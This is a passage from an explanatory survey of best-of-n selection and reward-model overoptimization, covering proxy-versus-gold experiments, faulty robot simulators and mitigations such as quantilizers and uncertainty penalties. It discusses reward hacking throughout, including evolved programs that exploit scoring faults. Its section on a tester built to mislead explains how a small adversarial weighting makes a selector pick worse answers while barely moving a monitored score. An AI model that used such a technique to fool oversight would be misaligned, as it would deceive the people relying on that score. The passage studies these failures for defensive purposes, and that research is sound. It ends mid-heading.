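Gao and colleagues also trained the generator by reinforcement learning against the same proxies. The gold score again rose and then fell, but along a different curve, d × (α − β log d). Both the rise and the fall took far more KL divergence under reinforcement learning than under best-of-n.

Best-of-n only reweights the generator's own answers, so its divergence grows with log n. In reinforcement learning, each step changes the model produced by the previous step, and the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. Some of that change may affect neither score. The divergence at which reinforcement learning starts to do harm therefore can't be used to calculate a safe n for best-of-n.

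The two methods looked more alike when the team plotted the gold score against the proxy score. Reinforcement learning at first needed a higher proxy score to reach the same gold score, but its gold score peaked higher. Penalizing KL divergence during training worked much like stopping early and did not measurably improve the gold score at a given divergence. The team warns that this result may depend on their training settings.

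### What the gold model leaves out

The experiment measures the gap between the proxy and the gold model, but not any gap between the gold model and what people want. The team calls this the main limitation of the work. In one example that shows the problem, they asked what is full of holes but still holds water, and used the 12-million-parameter proxy to select an answer.

| n | Answer returned | Proxy score | Gold score |
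|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rambling text about mussels and clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The traditional answer to the riddle is a sponge. A person would say that the system had the right answer at n = 10 and then lost it, but the gold score drops for the tornado answer and then reaches its highest value with the final answer. Scores for one question are much less regular than averages over many, so the example shows only that the gold model can be wrong too.

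The proxy and gold models may also make the same errors, since both use the GPT-3 architecture and the proxies learned from the gold model's labels. If both overrate long answers, selection will favour them and the gold score will not reveal the harm. The team mentions correlation between reward models as a reason the results might not transfer to real settings.

### A rule for the amount of data

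Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for how α and β depend on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose such a rule for the height of the peak in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*. They treat the true qualities of possible answers as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.

1. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, and the tester has no grounds for preferring any answer outside that set. The gain therefore can't exceed the expected top quality among 2M draws, which is at most about σ√(2 log 2M).
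2. Only a share p of the compared answers is relevant to any one prompt, which replaces log 2M with log(1 + 2pM).
3. The gain also can't exceed σ√(2K) at a KL divergence of K, the limit that Mroueh derived.

Together these give

gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

Up to a certain point, the limit depends on how strongly the system selects, and beyond that point on how much the tester has learned. Aouad and colleagues also show that a suitable set of comparisons can come within a constant factor of this limit, even with noisy labels.

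They tested the part of the rule about data with newer and larger models. The gold standard was a reward model with 70 billion parameters, and the proxies had 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They trained each proxy on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, then used it to choose from up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. They recorded the highest average gold score across the values of n they tried.

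For the smallest proxy, a curve based on √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gain, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for a straight line in M. A curve based on plain log M explained 99.0%, and the experiment could not distinguish it from √(log M) for this proxy. With the larger proxies and clean labels, √(log M) fitted significantly better. When the team added noise that changed about a third of the labels, the fits were somewhat worse but the pattern remained.

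The rule implies that adding data raises the peak slowly. If the gain were exactly proportional to √(log M), going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would increase the gain by only 40%. The fitted curves contain a constant, so the real ratio may differ.

The rule also suggests that n should increase with the amount of data, M. Because the KL divergence of best-of-n is about log n − 1, the useful n grows as some power of M. Under the upper limit, n could grow in proportion to M, but in the construction that comes close to that limit, extra candidates stop helping once n is on the order of √M. With 300,000 comparisons, these two rates give very different values of n, so the theory is not precise enough to set n in practice.

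The new rule does not describe the fall in quality after the peak. In the theory, the tester scores each answer at its expected quality given the comparisons, so a higher score always means higher quality on average. Selecting from more candidates with such a tester may stop helping, but it can't lower average quality. A fall requires something the theory leaves out, such as a trained proxy that assigns confident scores to answers its training did not cover.

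### Accuracy on problems with known answers

Yu and colleagues used problems with known answers, so they didn't need a gold model. They also used reward models that other developers had already trained, rather than ones weakened for the experiment. The generator was Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model from Meta. On GSM8K, they compared one reward model from the OpenAssistant project with two small Skywork models, doubling n from 1 to 512. With all three, accuracy rose and then fell as n increased. The OpenAssistant model did best, and the team also tested it on two harder problem sets.

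| Problems | Highest accuracy at any n | Accuracy at n = 512 |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 79.3% | 71.5% |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 11.5% | 8.5% |
| BigBench-Hard (varied reasoning) | 17.3% | 1.7% |

Some of the fall probably reflects formatting. The GSM8K prompt required the final number to appear after four hash marks. The team observes that most answers to the easier problems contained the right number, but not all of them used this format, and the reward model often gave high scores to answers that didn't. Formatting may explain even more of the BigBench-Hard result, because many of its questions offer a few options and 1.7% is below what guessing should achieve.

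The reward model did favour answers that ignored an instruction, which is still a failure, but a user who reads the whole answer would lose less than these figures imply. The reward model also overrated answers with plain mistakes. In one GSM8K problem, a boy sees 50 birds in total over two days. The reward model gave a high score to an answer that counted 50 birds on each day and a low score to one with the correct total.

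These curves seem to conflict with the results of Yano and colleagues, who found that average accuracy kept rising up to n = 8,192 with a Skywork model. The two teams used different problems, generators and versions of the reward model. Reward models from the same family can evidently improve results in one setting and start to harm them within a few hundred candidates in another.

### Robot control with a faulty simulator

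Best-of-n can also choose a robot's movements. A *vision-language-action model* converts camera images and an instruction, such as to put an apple on a plate, into commands for a robot. In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested selection with one such model on 60 simulated tasks, many of which required the robot to avoid obstacles or a human hand.

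At each planning step, the model proposes n short sequences of movements. A physics simulator tests each sequence by predicting its result over the next five control steps and scoring it, with equal weight on safety and progress. The robot carries out the highest-scoring sequence, and the process repeats up to 40 times in one attempt.

The team gave the simulator one of three faults: it misplaced objects at random, with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres in each direction, its simulated arm responded too weakly to commands, or the arm responded too strongly. An accurate copy of the simulator supplied the true score. The table pools all 60 tasks, and the middle row averages the three faults.

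| Selection | Safe completion | Attempts with a safety violation |
|---|---|---|
| One candidate | 43.8% | 10.3% |
| 75 candidates, faulty simulator | 47.0% | 9.1% |
| 75 candidates, accurate simulator | 49.8% | 4.5% |

On average, the faulty simulators still delivered about half the possible gain in safe completion, but only about a fifth of the possible reduction in violations. Misplaced objects hurt results the most, leaving safe completion at 44.5%, hardly better than with one candidate.

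Some groups of tasks did show a reversal. In the hardest tasks near people, with the arm that responded too strongly, safe completion fell from 82% at n = 30 to 70% at n = 75, and violations rose from 10% to 18%. Khattar and colleagues state that they picked such groups after seeing the results. There were 36 combinations of task group and fault, each with 50 attempts at each n, so chance alone would make some curves rise and fall. The 12-point drop is only six attempts. But safe completion still fell, from 77% to 64%, when each task was repeated 18 times instead of ten, so chance is a less likely explanation.

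The faulty simulator's score for the chosen movements also fell in this example, so it is not a clean Goodhart effect. Adding candidates can't lower the top score in any one situation, so the robot must have been getting into situations with worse options, perhaps because of earlier choices. The easiest obstacle tasks with misplaced objects are a better example. Between n = 30 and n = 75, the faulty simulator's score rose from 0.182 to 0.202, while the true score fell from 0.0229 to 0.0217 and safe completions fell from 16 to 10 out of 50.

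The team also examined single decisions, which removes the effect of earlier choices. For decisions with all 75 candidates saved, they considered only the first n and selected the most useful movement that the faulty simulator predicted to be safe. The number of decisions in which this movement was actually unsafe rose from 95 at n = 5 to 161 at n = 75. Some of the increase may come from 268 decisions that the count at n = 5 leaves out because none of the five candidates was predicted to be safe. The unsafe choices were a small share of many thousands of decisions. Rare errors matter more when the system selects repeatedly, because a 1% chance of a bad choice at each step becomes a 33% chance of at least one over 40 steps.

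### A tester built to mislead

The faults in these testers were accidental or random, but in a small experiment posted on an online forum, a researcher deliberately made a tester that favored wrong answers. The researcher started with an ordinary classifier trained to tell solutions with right answers from those with wrong ones. When this classifier selected among a weak model's solutions to MATH problems, the share of correct answers often rose and then fell as candidates were added.

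The researcher then subtracted a little of a stronger classifier's score, so that the system returned the candidate with the highest value of

(1 − ε) × weak score − ε × strong score.

When ε is small, the choice depends almost entirely on the weak score, but when weak scores are close, the strong score makes the system choose the worse answer. Suppose two solutions have weak scores of 0.80 and 0.79, and the strong classifier gives them 0.9 and 0.1. With ε = 0.05 the totals are 0.715 and 0.746, so the system returns the second. Its weak score is only 0.01 lower, so anyone monitoring that score would notice almost nothing. In the experiment, too, correctness fell a long way before the weak score fell much. Adding candidates produces more near-ties at the top, which give such a tester more chances to select a worse answer.

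The researcher presented these as quick results and listed several reservations. It is unclear why anyone would use an untrusted tester when they could use the weak score directly. In practice the generator is more likely to be the untrusted model, and it would have to write subtly wrong answers, which is probably harder than selecting them. The strong classifier was not trained to imitate the weak one, so the experiment can't show how large an ε a real tester could reach without being detected. Mathematics may also be a poor guide to other kinds of reasoning. The experiment is best read as a worst case. It shows how much harm a tester can do while still agreeing closely with a trusted score, but it is not evidence that real testers behave this way.

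### How often quality falls, and how soon

These experiments can't show how often reversal occurs, because most of them set out to study it. Experiments on broader collections of tasks are a better guide. Across the 60 robot tasks, selection with a faulty tester still helped at n = 75. Yano and colleagues' average accuracy rose throughout, and Gui and colleagues rarely found the top-scoring answers to be worse than average. Average quality over many different tasks therefore seems to fall less often than the best-known curves suggest. But an average can hide declines on particular questions, or with a particular tester on one kind of question, and these are fairly common.

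The n at which quality starts to fall varies between experiments. Cobbe and colleagues' verifier peaked at 400 candidates, Yu and colleagues' reward models peaked somewhere below 512, and some groups in the robot study did worse beyond 30. In one robot task, handing over a drink can, success fell from five attempts in ten at n = 5 to one in ten at n = 75, though ten attempts are too few to locate a peak. In Gao and colleagues' formula, the peak's position depends on the ratio of α to β, which has to be measured for each tester.

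Artificial testers exaggerate the problem in some ways. A proxy with 12 million parameters is tiny, and an error of 10 centimetres is large for a robot grasping a can. But artificial experiments can also make testers look better than they are. Gao et al. and Aouad et al. trained their proxies on answers from the same kind of generator they later selected from, and used consistent labels in their main experiments. A reward model bought or downloaded for general use has neither advantage, and the ones Yu et al. downloaded failed within a few hundred candidates.

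The testers in these experiments were also small by current standards. The 70-billion-parameter reward model served only as the gold standard, so its mistakes were not measured. β fell steadily as proxy size increased, which suggests that a 70-billion-parameter tester would lose less quality past its peak, but extending the trend that far from 3 billion parameters is a guess.

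## Ways to select less hard or more cautiously

An operator who can't get a better tester can still change how the system uses the scores. Some remedies reduce selection pressure, and others lower the scores of doubtful answers before the system selects one. Papers often compare their remedies with best-of-n at an n that is already too large, which is easier to beat than best-of-n at its best n.

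### Stopping early

The simplest way to reduce pressure is to draw fewer candidates, but the best number differs between questions, and the system doesn't know which of its candidates are right. Yano and colleagues propose a stopping rule that needs only the scores. As candidates arrive, the system fits two normal curves to their scores. It treats the curve with the higher mean as the right answers and the other as the wrong ones, and uses their means and standard deviations to estimate n*, where the top wrong score catches up with the top right one. It stops when

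1. it has drawn at least 32 candidates,
2. the lower curve has the larger spread, and
3. the estimate of n* is no larger than the number already drawn.

It then returns the highest-scoring candidate so far. The minimum is 32 because the theory's approximation for top scores is unreliable in small samples, and is still off by 3–4% at n = 32. This minimum can reduce accuracy. In the earlier invented example, where wrong answers varied more than right ones, accuracy peaks at 73% with five candidates and falls to about 59% at 32. The rule would miss the peak but avoid the drop to 9% at n = 1,000.

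Yano and colleagues tested the rule with RAMO, a reward model with which accuracy fell especially often as more candidates were drawn. On problems where more candidates lowered accuracy, the rule beat ordinary best-of-n and drew far fewer candidates. Where more candidates steadily raised accuracy, the rule was no more accurate than best-of-n. A system can't sort new questions into these two groups in advance, so the benefit to a user depends on how common each group is.

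The rule can fail if the higher curve does not represent the right answers. This happens when the reward model overrates a fluent mistake that the generator makes often, or when every candidate is wrong, since the fit still produces two curves. Yano and colleagues argue that this is rare, because right answers usually have the higher mean score, and they add a safeguard. They leave open what to do when the scores don't form two groups or are far from normal. This is a limitation because, in their own tests, the normal distribution often fitted the scores of wrong answers badly.

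### Finding the best n from labelled answers

Khalaf and colleagues use data on true quality instead. Their method, HedgeTune, starts with answers for which the operator has both a proxy score and a measure of true quality, perhaps from a judge too expensive to use on every query. It uses them to estimate Q(u), the average quality of answers at percentile u, and looks for the n at which the slope of the winner's expected quality is zero:

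∫ Q(u) × (1 + n log u) × u^(n − 1) du = 0, taken from 0 to 1.

The operator solves for n once and reuses it for later queries. The method assumes that the labelled answers resemble the later ones and that quality has a single peak. A slope of zero can also mark a low point if quality falls before it rises, so the operator should check the values on either side.

The number of labels limits how large an n the method can assess. The result of best-of-1,000 depends mostly on answers in the top 0.1% by score, and a random set of 2,000 labelled answers contains about two of those.

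### Choosing less strictly

In *soft best-of-n*, the system draws n candidates as usual but picks one at random, giving higher-scoring candidates a greater chance. Candidate i has a weight of

exp(b × rᵢ),

where rᵢ is its proxy score and b is a number the operator sets. At b = 0 all candidates are equally likely, and as b grows the method approaches ordinary best-of-n. With the five candidates in the cinema example, the results are as follows.

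| b | Chance of returning a right answer | Chance of returning the £20 answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 20% |
| 2 | 41% | 32% |
| 5 | 35% | 53% |
| 10 | 18% | 80% |
| no limit | 0% | 100% |

A small b avoids the collapse but gives almost no improvement over a random pick. Ordinary best-of-2 did better in this example, with 50%.

Soft selection also limits pressure when n is large. Aminian and colleagues show that for scores between 0 and 1, the KL divergence from the generator is at most

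log[n / (1 + (n − 1) × e^(−b))].

As n grows, this limit approaches b. With b = 2, the divergence can never exceed 2 nats, however many candidates the system draws.

They also compare upper bounds on how far each method falls short of the best possible answer. The bound for ordinary best-of-n depends on the tester's largest error. The bound for soft best-of-n instead uses an average that gives large errors extra weight, plus a term that accounts for not always taking the top answer. Ordinary best-of-n has the smaller bound if the tester makes no errors, but soft best-of-n can have the smaller one if the tester is imperfect and b is chosen suitably. A smaller upper bound does not prove better results, because either method may do much better than its bound.

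To test this, Aminian and colleagues had a one-billion-parameter model answer prompts designed to draw out harmful replies, and a language model rated how harmless each returned answer was. With a weak reward model, ordinary best-of-n got worse at large n, and soft selection reduced the decline. But the choice of reward model mattered far more than the selection rule. Average harmlessness stayed within a few hundredths of 0.5 in every setting with the weak reward model, and rose above 0.8 with a stronger one.

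Khalaf and colleagues propose another variant, *Best-of-Poisson*, which selects the top score but varies the number of candidates. For each query the system draws a random whole number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, adds one, and runs best-of-n with the result. Averaging n u^(n − 1) over these values of n gives the factor by which the method multiplies the probability of an answer at percentile u:

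(μu + 1) × e^(μ(u − 1)).

This is very close to the exponential factor that gives the highest average score for a given KL divergence. When scores are uniformly distributed, the two differ in KL divergence by at most 0.007 nats at the same average score. μ need not be a whole number, so the operator can also set a selection pressure between those of best-of-1 and best-of-2.

Best-of-Poisson doesn't prevent overoptimization by itself. With an average of 16 candidates, its winner averages the 93.8th percentile, compared with the 94.1st for best-of-16, so the two are about equally exposed to the tester's mistakes. Avoiding overoptimization depends on choosing μ well, which again requires data on true quality.

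HedgeTune can set b or μ as well as n. In an artificial test, Khalaf and colleagues took 60,000 summaries of one Reddit post and made true quality equal to the proxy score, except among the top 5%, where quality fell as the score rose. From about 50 candidates upwards, tuned soft best-of-n achieved about 10% higher quality than ordinary best-of-n. In a second test, the proxies were trained reward models with 44 million parameters, and a larger reward model was the gold standard. Tuned soft best-of-n reached the peak quality and did not decline as n grew, so its main advantage is protection against too large an n. When a proxy's scores consistently conflicted with the gold model's, the best setting was b = 0, which ignores the proxy.

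### Drawing at random from the top

Jessica Taylor proposed a different way to limit selection pressure, intended for AI systems in general. *New paper* (2015), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), summarises her work. Her *quantilizer* starts with a base distribution of actions, such as those a person might take, and ranks them by score. It then picks at random from the top share q, without favouring the highest scores within that share. For a language model, the generator's distribution can serve as the base.

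The quantilizer has a guarantee that doesn't depend on the tester's accuracy. Suppose each answer y does some harm c(y) ≥ 0, which the tester may miss completely.

1. Answers in the top share q become 1/q times as probable, and all others get a probability of zero.
2. No answer therefore becomes more than 1/q times as probable as it was.
3. Expected harm is the sum of probability times harm, so it is at most 1/q times the expected harm of a single answer from the generator.

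Drawing at random from the top 10% of answers (q = 0.1) can raise expected harm at most tenfold. Best-of-n can raise it at most n-fold, because it makes no answer more than n times as probable. Best-of-ten therefore has the same limit, although the two methods choose differently.

| Measure | Random draw from top 10% | Best of ten | Best of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average percentile | 95 | 91 | 99.9 |
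| Average score, if normal (standard deviations) | 1.75 | 1.54 | 3.24 |
| Chance that the answer is outside the top 10% | 0% | 35% | almost 0% |
| Chance that the answer is in the top 0.1% | 1% | 1% | 63% |
| Limit on expected harm | 10 times | 10 times | 1,000 times |

The random draw has the higher average score because it never returns an answer from the lower 90%, while the best of ten does about a third of the time. If the top 0.1% consists of bad answers that the tester greatly overrates, both methods return one about 1% of the time. But the random draw needs far more computation. With only ten candidates, the top 10% is a single candidate, so the rule is the same as best-of-ten. To come close to the results in the left-hand column, a system might draw 1,000 candidates and pick one of the top 100 at random.

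The advantage is that the risk stops growing with the number of candidates. In the invented example where wrong answers vary more than right ones, best-of-1,000 is right 9% of the time. A random draw from the top 10% of a very large set is right 69% of the time, slightly below the 73% of best-of-5. Choosing the share well still matters, because a draw from the top 20% is right 74% of the time and one from the top 1% only 35%.

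Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, analyse the same rule as a variant of best-of-n that draws N candidates and returns a random one from the top N/M. They prove that their guarantee doesn't weaken as N grows, but the operator still has to choose M. They expect ordinary best-of-n to remain the usual method where this stability isn't needed.

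The limit on harm is only useful if the generator rarely causes harm. If one answer in 10,000 is harmful, a tenfold increase means one in 1,000. If one in ten is harmful, a tenfold increase would make every answer harmful, so the limit rules nothing out. The forum post *when to use quantilization* explains why rarity may be a fair assumption: people who write a reward function may forget some possible failures, but they should not forget mistakes they often make themselves. This is less convincing for language models, where the generator and tester may share a misconception. MIRI notes that quantilizers do badly in repeated games. If harm depends on a whole sequence of choices, a factor of ten for each choice becomes a factor of 100 after two.

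### Lowering the score of unfamiliar answers

The remaining remedies change the scores. Yu and colleagues assume that a reward model is least reliable on answers unlike those it usually scores, so their method, *caution*, subtracts a penalty for unfamiliarity from each answer's score.

To measure unfamiliarity, they train a small network, the predictor, to reproduce the reward model's internal features, the numbers that one of its layers computes from a question and an answer. They train it only on typical answers from the generator, so it should predict the features well for similar answers and badly for unusual ones. If α is the squared prediction error, the system returns the answer with the highest value of

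r̂ − λα,

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Training the predictor requires no labels for right and wrong answers.

Yu and colleagues trained the predictor on answers to GSM8K training problems and used it on all three problem sets from their earlier comparison. The table gives accuracy with 512 candidates.

| Problems | Reward model alone | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
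| GSM8K | 71.5% | 81.1% | 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 8.5% | 10.1% | 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard | 1.7% | 11.0% | 22.1% |

The penalty helped on every set, but it didn't always stop accuracy from falling as n grew. On BigBench-Hard, accuracy with the combined score still dropped from a peak of 18.5% to 11.0%. On GSM8K it peaked at 82.6%, 3.3 percentage points above the reward model's own peak of 79.3%. The paper also reports a 15.5% improvement, but that compares the combined score's peak with the reward model's final accuracy. At n = 512 for both, the relative improvement is 13.4%.

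On the two harder sets, the system did best when it ignored the reward model and returned the most familiar answer. This suggests part of the gain comes from avoiding a bad reward model rather than correcting it. Formatting probably accounts for another part. In one example, adding the penalty moved a wrong answer from first to 996th of 1,000 candidates. The answer lacked the required marker before the final number, and the team thinks this probably made it look unfamiliar. A simple check for the marker would also have caught it.

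Accuracy depends on which features the predictor learns. When it learned features from a random network instead of the reward model, accuracy on GSM8K at n = 512 reached only 74.9% at the best setting of λ. A larger predictor reproduced the reward model's features more accurately but selected slightly worse answers, because it also predicted unusual answers well. Fairly strong penalties gave the best results, and finding the right strength requires some problems with known answers.

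The method fails when unfamiliar answers are good or familiar ones are bad. For example, it will penalise an original proof and let through a common misconception. It also does little to filter out ordinary wrong answers that happen to score highly, like those selected at large n in the invented example.

### Combining several reward models

An *ensemble* scores each candidate with several reward models. The system can use the average score or, more cautiously, the lowest. Suppose one reward model gives the £20 answer in the cinema example 0.81 but two others give it 0.40 and 0.45, while all three give the first £28 answer about 0.60. The £28 answer, which is correct, then wins on both measures. But if all three models overrate the £20 answer's numbered steps and closing check, the £20 answer still wins.

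A short calculation shows how much shared error matters. If each of k reward models has an error variance of v, and the errors of any two have a correlation of c, the variance of their average error is

v × [c + (1 − c)/k].

If errors are normal and independent of quality, with v = 1 and 100 candidates, a single reward model returns an answer 1.77 standard deviations above average in quality. Averaging five reward models with uncorrelated errors raises this to 2.29. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging five gives 1.98, and adding more can raise this to at most 2.05. A perfect tester would give 2.51.

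Aminian and colleagues cite a paper by Eisenstein and colleagues whose title states that ensembles of reward models "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". Scoring with five reward models also takes about five times the computation of scoring with one of the same size.

### Whether best-of-n is itself the wrong rule

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025), by Audrey Huang, Adam Block and colleagues, argues that best-of-n is a poor rule even when the operator chooses n well, because it can fall further short of a good model than it needs to, given the tester's accuracy. Sriraman and Block reach the opposite conclusion under different assumptions.

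Huang and colleagues measure the tester's accuracy by its mean squared error on typical answers from the generator, and success by the average true quality of the returned answer. A tester with a small mean squared error can still make large mistakes on rare answers. Suppose quality runs from 0 to 1 and a tester is exact except on one answer in 100, which it overrates by 0.5. Its mean squared error is 0.01 × 0.5² = 0.0025, so its root-mean-square error ε is only 0.05. But a set of 100 candidates has a 63% chance of containing at least one overrated answer.

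A tester with a root-mean-square error of ε can overrate one answer in n by ε√n, and best-of-n will often select that answer. Huang and colleagues construct cases in which the shortfall is at least about 0.17 × ε√n. With ε = 0.05 and n = 100, this lower bound is about 0.08 on the scale from 0 to 1.

Their alternative penalises the *χ² divergence* from the generator, which averages the square of the relative change in each answer's probability. It grows much faster than KL divergence. For best-of-n without ties, χ² is n²/(2n − 1) − 1. At n = 100, this is about 49, while the KL divergence is 3.6 nats. The penalty therefore strongly discourages the system from concentrating on a few rare answers, and the method's performance does not fall as n grows.

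Sriraman and Block change both measures. They measure the tester's error by how often it ranks two typical answers in the wrong order, as judged by true quality. They measure success by win rate against a fresh answer from the generator, also judged by true quality.

| | Huang and colleagues | Sriraman and Block |
|---|---|---|
| Tester's error | Mean squared error of its scores | Share of pairs it ranks wrongly |
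| Success | Average true quality | True win rate |
| Verdict on best-of-n with the best n | Suboptimal | Optimal up to a logarithmic factor |
| Proposed alternative | χ² penalty | Random choice from the top 1/M |

Their bound on the shortfall has two parts. The first covers the harm from the tester's mistakes, and grows roughly in proportion to n times the share of misranked pairs. The second covers the chance that the system hasn't drawn a good enough answer, and shrinks as n grows. They also prove that no method with the same access to the generator and tester can guarantee a much smaller shortfall.

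The main difference is that win rate ignores how much better or worse an answer is. Suppose one system beats the generator's usual answer 95% of the time and otherwise returns a disastrous one, while another beats it 90% of the time and is otherwise only slightly worse. The first has the higher win rate, but the second may have a much higher average quality. Earlier proofs against best-of-n rely on rare answers whose quality is very different from the rest, which hardly affect a win rate. A small error on pairs does not guarantee good average quality, as Sriraman and Block acknowledge, so their result doesn't contradict the earlier proofs.

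They defend win rate because reward models learn from comparisons, which show only which answer people prefer. Doubling all of a reward model's scores changes its squared error but not which answer it selects. This is a good argument for using win rate in chat or creative writing, where most bad answers are merely disappointing. Average quality seems the better measure when a rare bad answer could do serious damage.

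For questions with only right and wrong answers, the two measures rank systems the same way. The win rate is 50% plus half the gain in accuracy, so if the generator is right 50% of the time and the system 70%, the system's win rate is 60%. Both papers conclude that best-of-n is optimal here if the operator chooses n well.

Sriraman and Block report that, in practice, best-of-n with a well-chosen n mostly did better than the χ² method or needed fewer candidates. Yu and colleagues call the χ² method too conservative. Adam Block co-wrote both of these papers and the one on the χ² method, so the criticisms are not independent.

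### What scores alone can't provide

Sriraman and Block's favourable verdict holds only if n is chosen well, which requires knowing how often the tester ranks pairs wrongly. Setting M for their random choice from the top requires similar information. The other remedies also depend on something the scores don't contain.

If two questions produce the same scores but the top answers are right for one and wrong for the other, any rule that uses only the scores must be too cautious on one or not cautious enough on the other. Yano and colleagues' stopping rule avoids this problem through the assumption that the higher curve represents the right answers. Caution relies on familiar answers being more reliable, an ensemble on its members making different mistakes, and clustering on correct programs agreeing more often than wrong ones. A quantilizer needs no assumption about the tester, but its guarantee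 is useful only if the generator's answers are seldom harmful.

Labelled answers can replace or test these assumptions, and they are most informative near the top of the score range. A random sample of 1,000 answers includes only about ten from the top 1%, so an operator could instead have people check 200 answers from the top 1% and 200 from the next 9%. That would estimate the difference in accuracy between the two groups to within about ten percentage points. If the top 1% were clearly less accurate, the operator would have good reason to keep n well below 100, at least for questions like those in the sample.

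## What is retained, and whether errors are selected or pursued

Setting n too high in plain best-of-n may produce a bad answer, but it doesn't affect later queries. The system keeps one candidate and deletes the others, and neither the generator nor the tester changes. If the tester overrates a certain kind of wrong answer, returning one doesn't make the system more likely to return another on a later query.

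Some uses of best-of-n carry the result of one selection into the next. In a conversation, the returned answer becomes part of the next prompt. A robot that uses best-of-n to choose each movement must start from where the last movement left it. Other systems deliberately keep the winning candidates, to breed new candidates from them or to train the generator on them, and these systems can also preserve the tester's mistakes.

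### Gabora's objection from inheritance

Gabora also argues that Simonton's theory lacks a mechanism of inheritance. Natural selection explains how a population changes from one generation to the next, and it requires offspring to resemble their parents. Organisms are variants if they descend from a common ancestor, and biologists can measure how closely they are related. But any idea can combine with any other, so she sees no basis for deciding which ideas are variants of one another.

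She also thinks that selection solves a puzzle about species that doesn't arise for ideas. Organisms don't pass on what they acquire during their lives (a child does not inherit its mother's tattoo), yet species still adapt. Darwin explained this by selection among inherited differences. People, by contrast, do pass on the improvements they make to ideas.

Gabora's objection is correct about the label "Darwinian", since no candidate in best-of-n descends from another. Campbell's scheme still applies, because it requires only that the system preserve what the selector picks, and returning an answer does that. Her complaint that this leaves an ordinary two-stage theory may be fair for creativity, but best-of-n does have two stages. Without inheritance, best-of-n has no way to accumulate small improvements.

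### Single-step and cumulative selection

The biologist Richard Dawkins showed how much this matters in his 1986 book *The Blind Watchmaker*, using a line from *Hamlet*, METHINKS IT IS LIKE A WEASEL. The line has 28 characters including spaces, so a monkey typing at random on 27 keys has one chance in 27²⁸, or about 10⁴⁰, of producing it on a given attempt. Dawkins calls this *single-step selection*, because every attempt starts from scratch.

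In *cumulative selection*, a computer program copies a random string many times with occasional errors, keeps the copy most like the target sentence, and repeats the process with that copy. One of Dawkins's runs reached the target in 43 generations.

The difference is easy to calculate in a simpler version, in which the program changes one character at a time and keeps a change only if it makes the string more like the target.

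1. If m characters are wrong, a random change hits one of them with probability m/28 and puts in the right character with probability 1/27.
2. The next improvement therefore takes 28 × 27 / m = 756/m attempts on average.
3. Starting with 27 wrong characters, the whole sentence takes 756 × (1/27 + 1/26 + … + 1/2 + 1) attempts, or about 2,900.

If the program keeps each correct character, the total waiting time is the sum of the waiting times for the individual characters. Best-of-n does badly at this task because it is single-step selection. All the characters have to be right in the same string, and the probability of that is the product of their individual probabilities. The best of a thousand random strings typically has five characters right, and the best of a million has eight.

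A language model is a far better generator than a monkey typing at random, but the same arithmetic applies to answers it rarely produces. Suppose an answer takes 20 steps, and the model gets each one right half the time. It will get all 20 right about once in a million attempts. A system that could test each step and keep the right ones would need about 40 single-step attempts.

Dawkins warned that his example is misleading in one respect, because evolution has no distant target to compare each generation with. His program also gave credit for partial success. If it had accepted only the complete sentence, every earlier string would have scored the same, and selecting among them would have achieved nothing. Cumulative selection therefore needs a tester that scores failed attempts differently when one is slightly better than another.

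### Breeding from the winners

Several systems add inheritance by having a language model edit earlier winners. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes one such system, DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which searches for programs that solve mathematical and engineering problems.

1. The system keeps a population of programs, each of which is a possible solution.
2. It gives some of the better ones to a language model, which alters them to produce new programs.
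3. An evaluator, usually supplied by the user, runs and scores the new programs.
4. The better ones join the population and can become parents in their turn.

New programs inherit from earlier ones through the prompt, while the model's parameters stay the same. Improvements accumulate, but Gabora would not call this Darwinian either, because the model tends to make edits that are likely to help.

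Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, write that DeepMind's earlier FunSearch found new mathematical constructions in this way, and that AlphaEvolve extended the method to algorithms and low-level code for chips. To measure how much evolution adds to independent sampling, they ran three systems, OpenEvolve and the newer EvoX and AdaEvolve (both 2026), on five tasks with a small OpenAI model, and compared them with the best of up to 8,000 independently drawn programs.

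Each bred program used about six times as many tokens as an independent one, mainly because its prompt had to include earlier programs. With equal numbers of tokens, and after removing programs that exploited faults in the scoring, evolution was ahead by 5% or less in 11 of the 15 combinations of system and task, slightly behind in one, and ahead by 23–28% in the other three. All three involved the Heilbronn problem, which asks for points to be arranged so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible. Oved and colleagues explain that this task allows a long series of improvements, so editing a good program keeps producing better ones. Evolution was still improving when the comparison ended, so more tokens might increase its lead.

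*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) had reported a similar result. Each method had a budget of $20 per problem on nine mathematical problems from the AlphaEvolve work. Plain best-of-n matched or beat ShinkaEvolve, an open-source evolutionary system, on four of them. A second simple method, which showed the model a random choice of earlier programs that had run successfully, did so on six. This method had inheritance but hardly any selection. The team could afford only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem, so the individual comparisons are uncertain. Best-of-n again did worst on the Heilbronn problem.

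These gains are tiny compared with those in Dawkins's example because a language model's first attempt is often already good. How people state the problem can also matter more than the search. On one problem, where lower is better, every method that Gideoni and colleagues tested improved the known bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. After the team reformulated the problem, every method reached 0.3482.

### How breeding spreads a tester's mistakes

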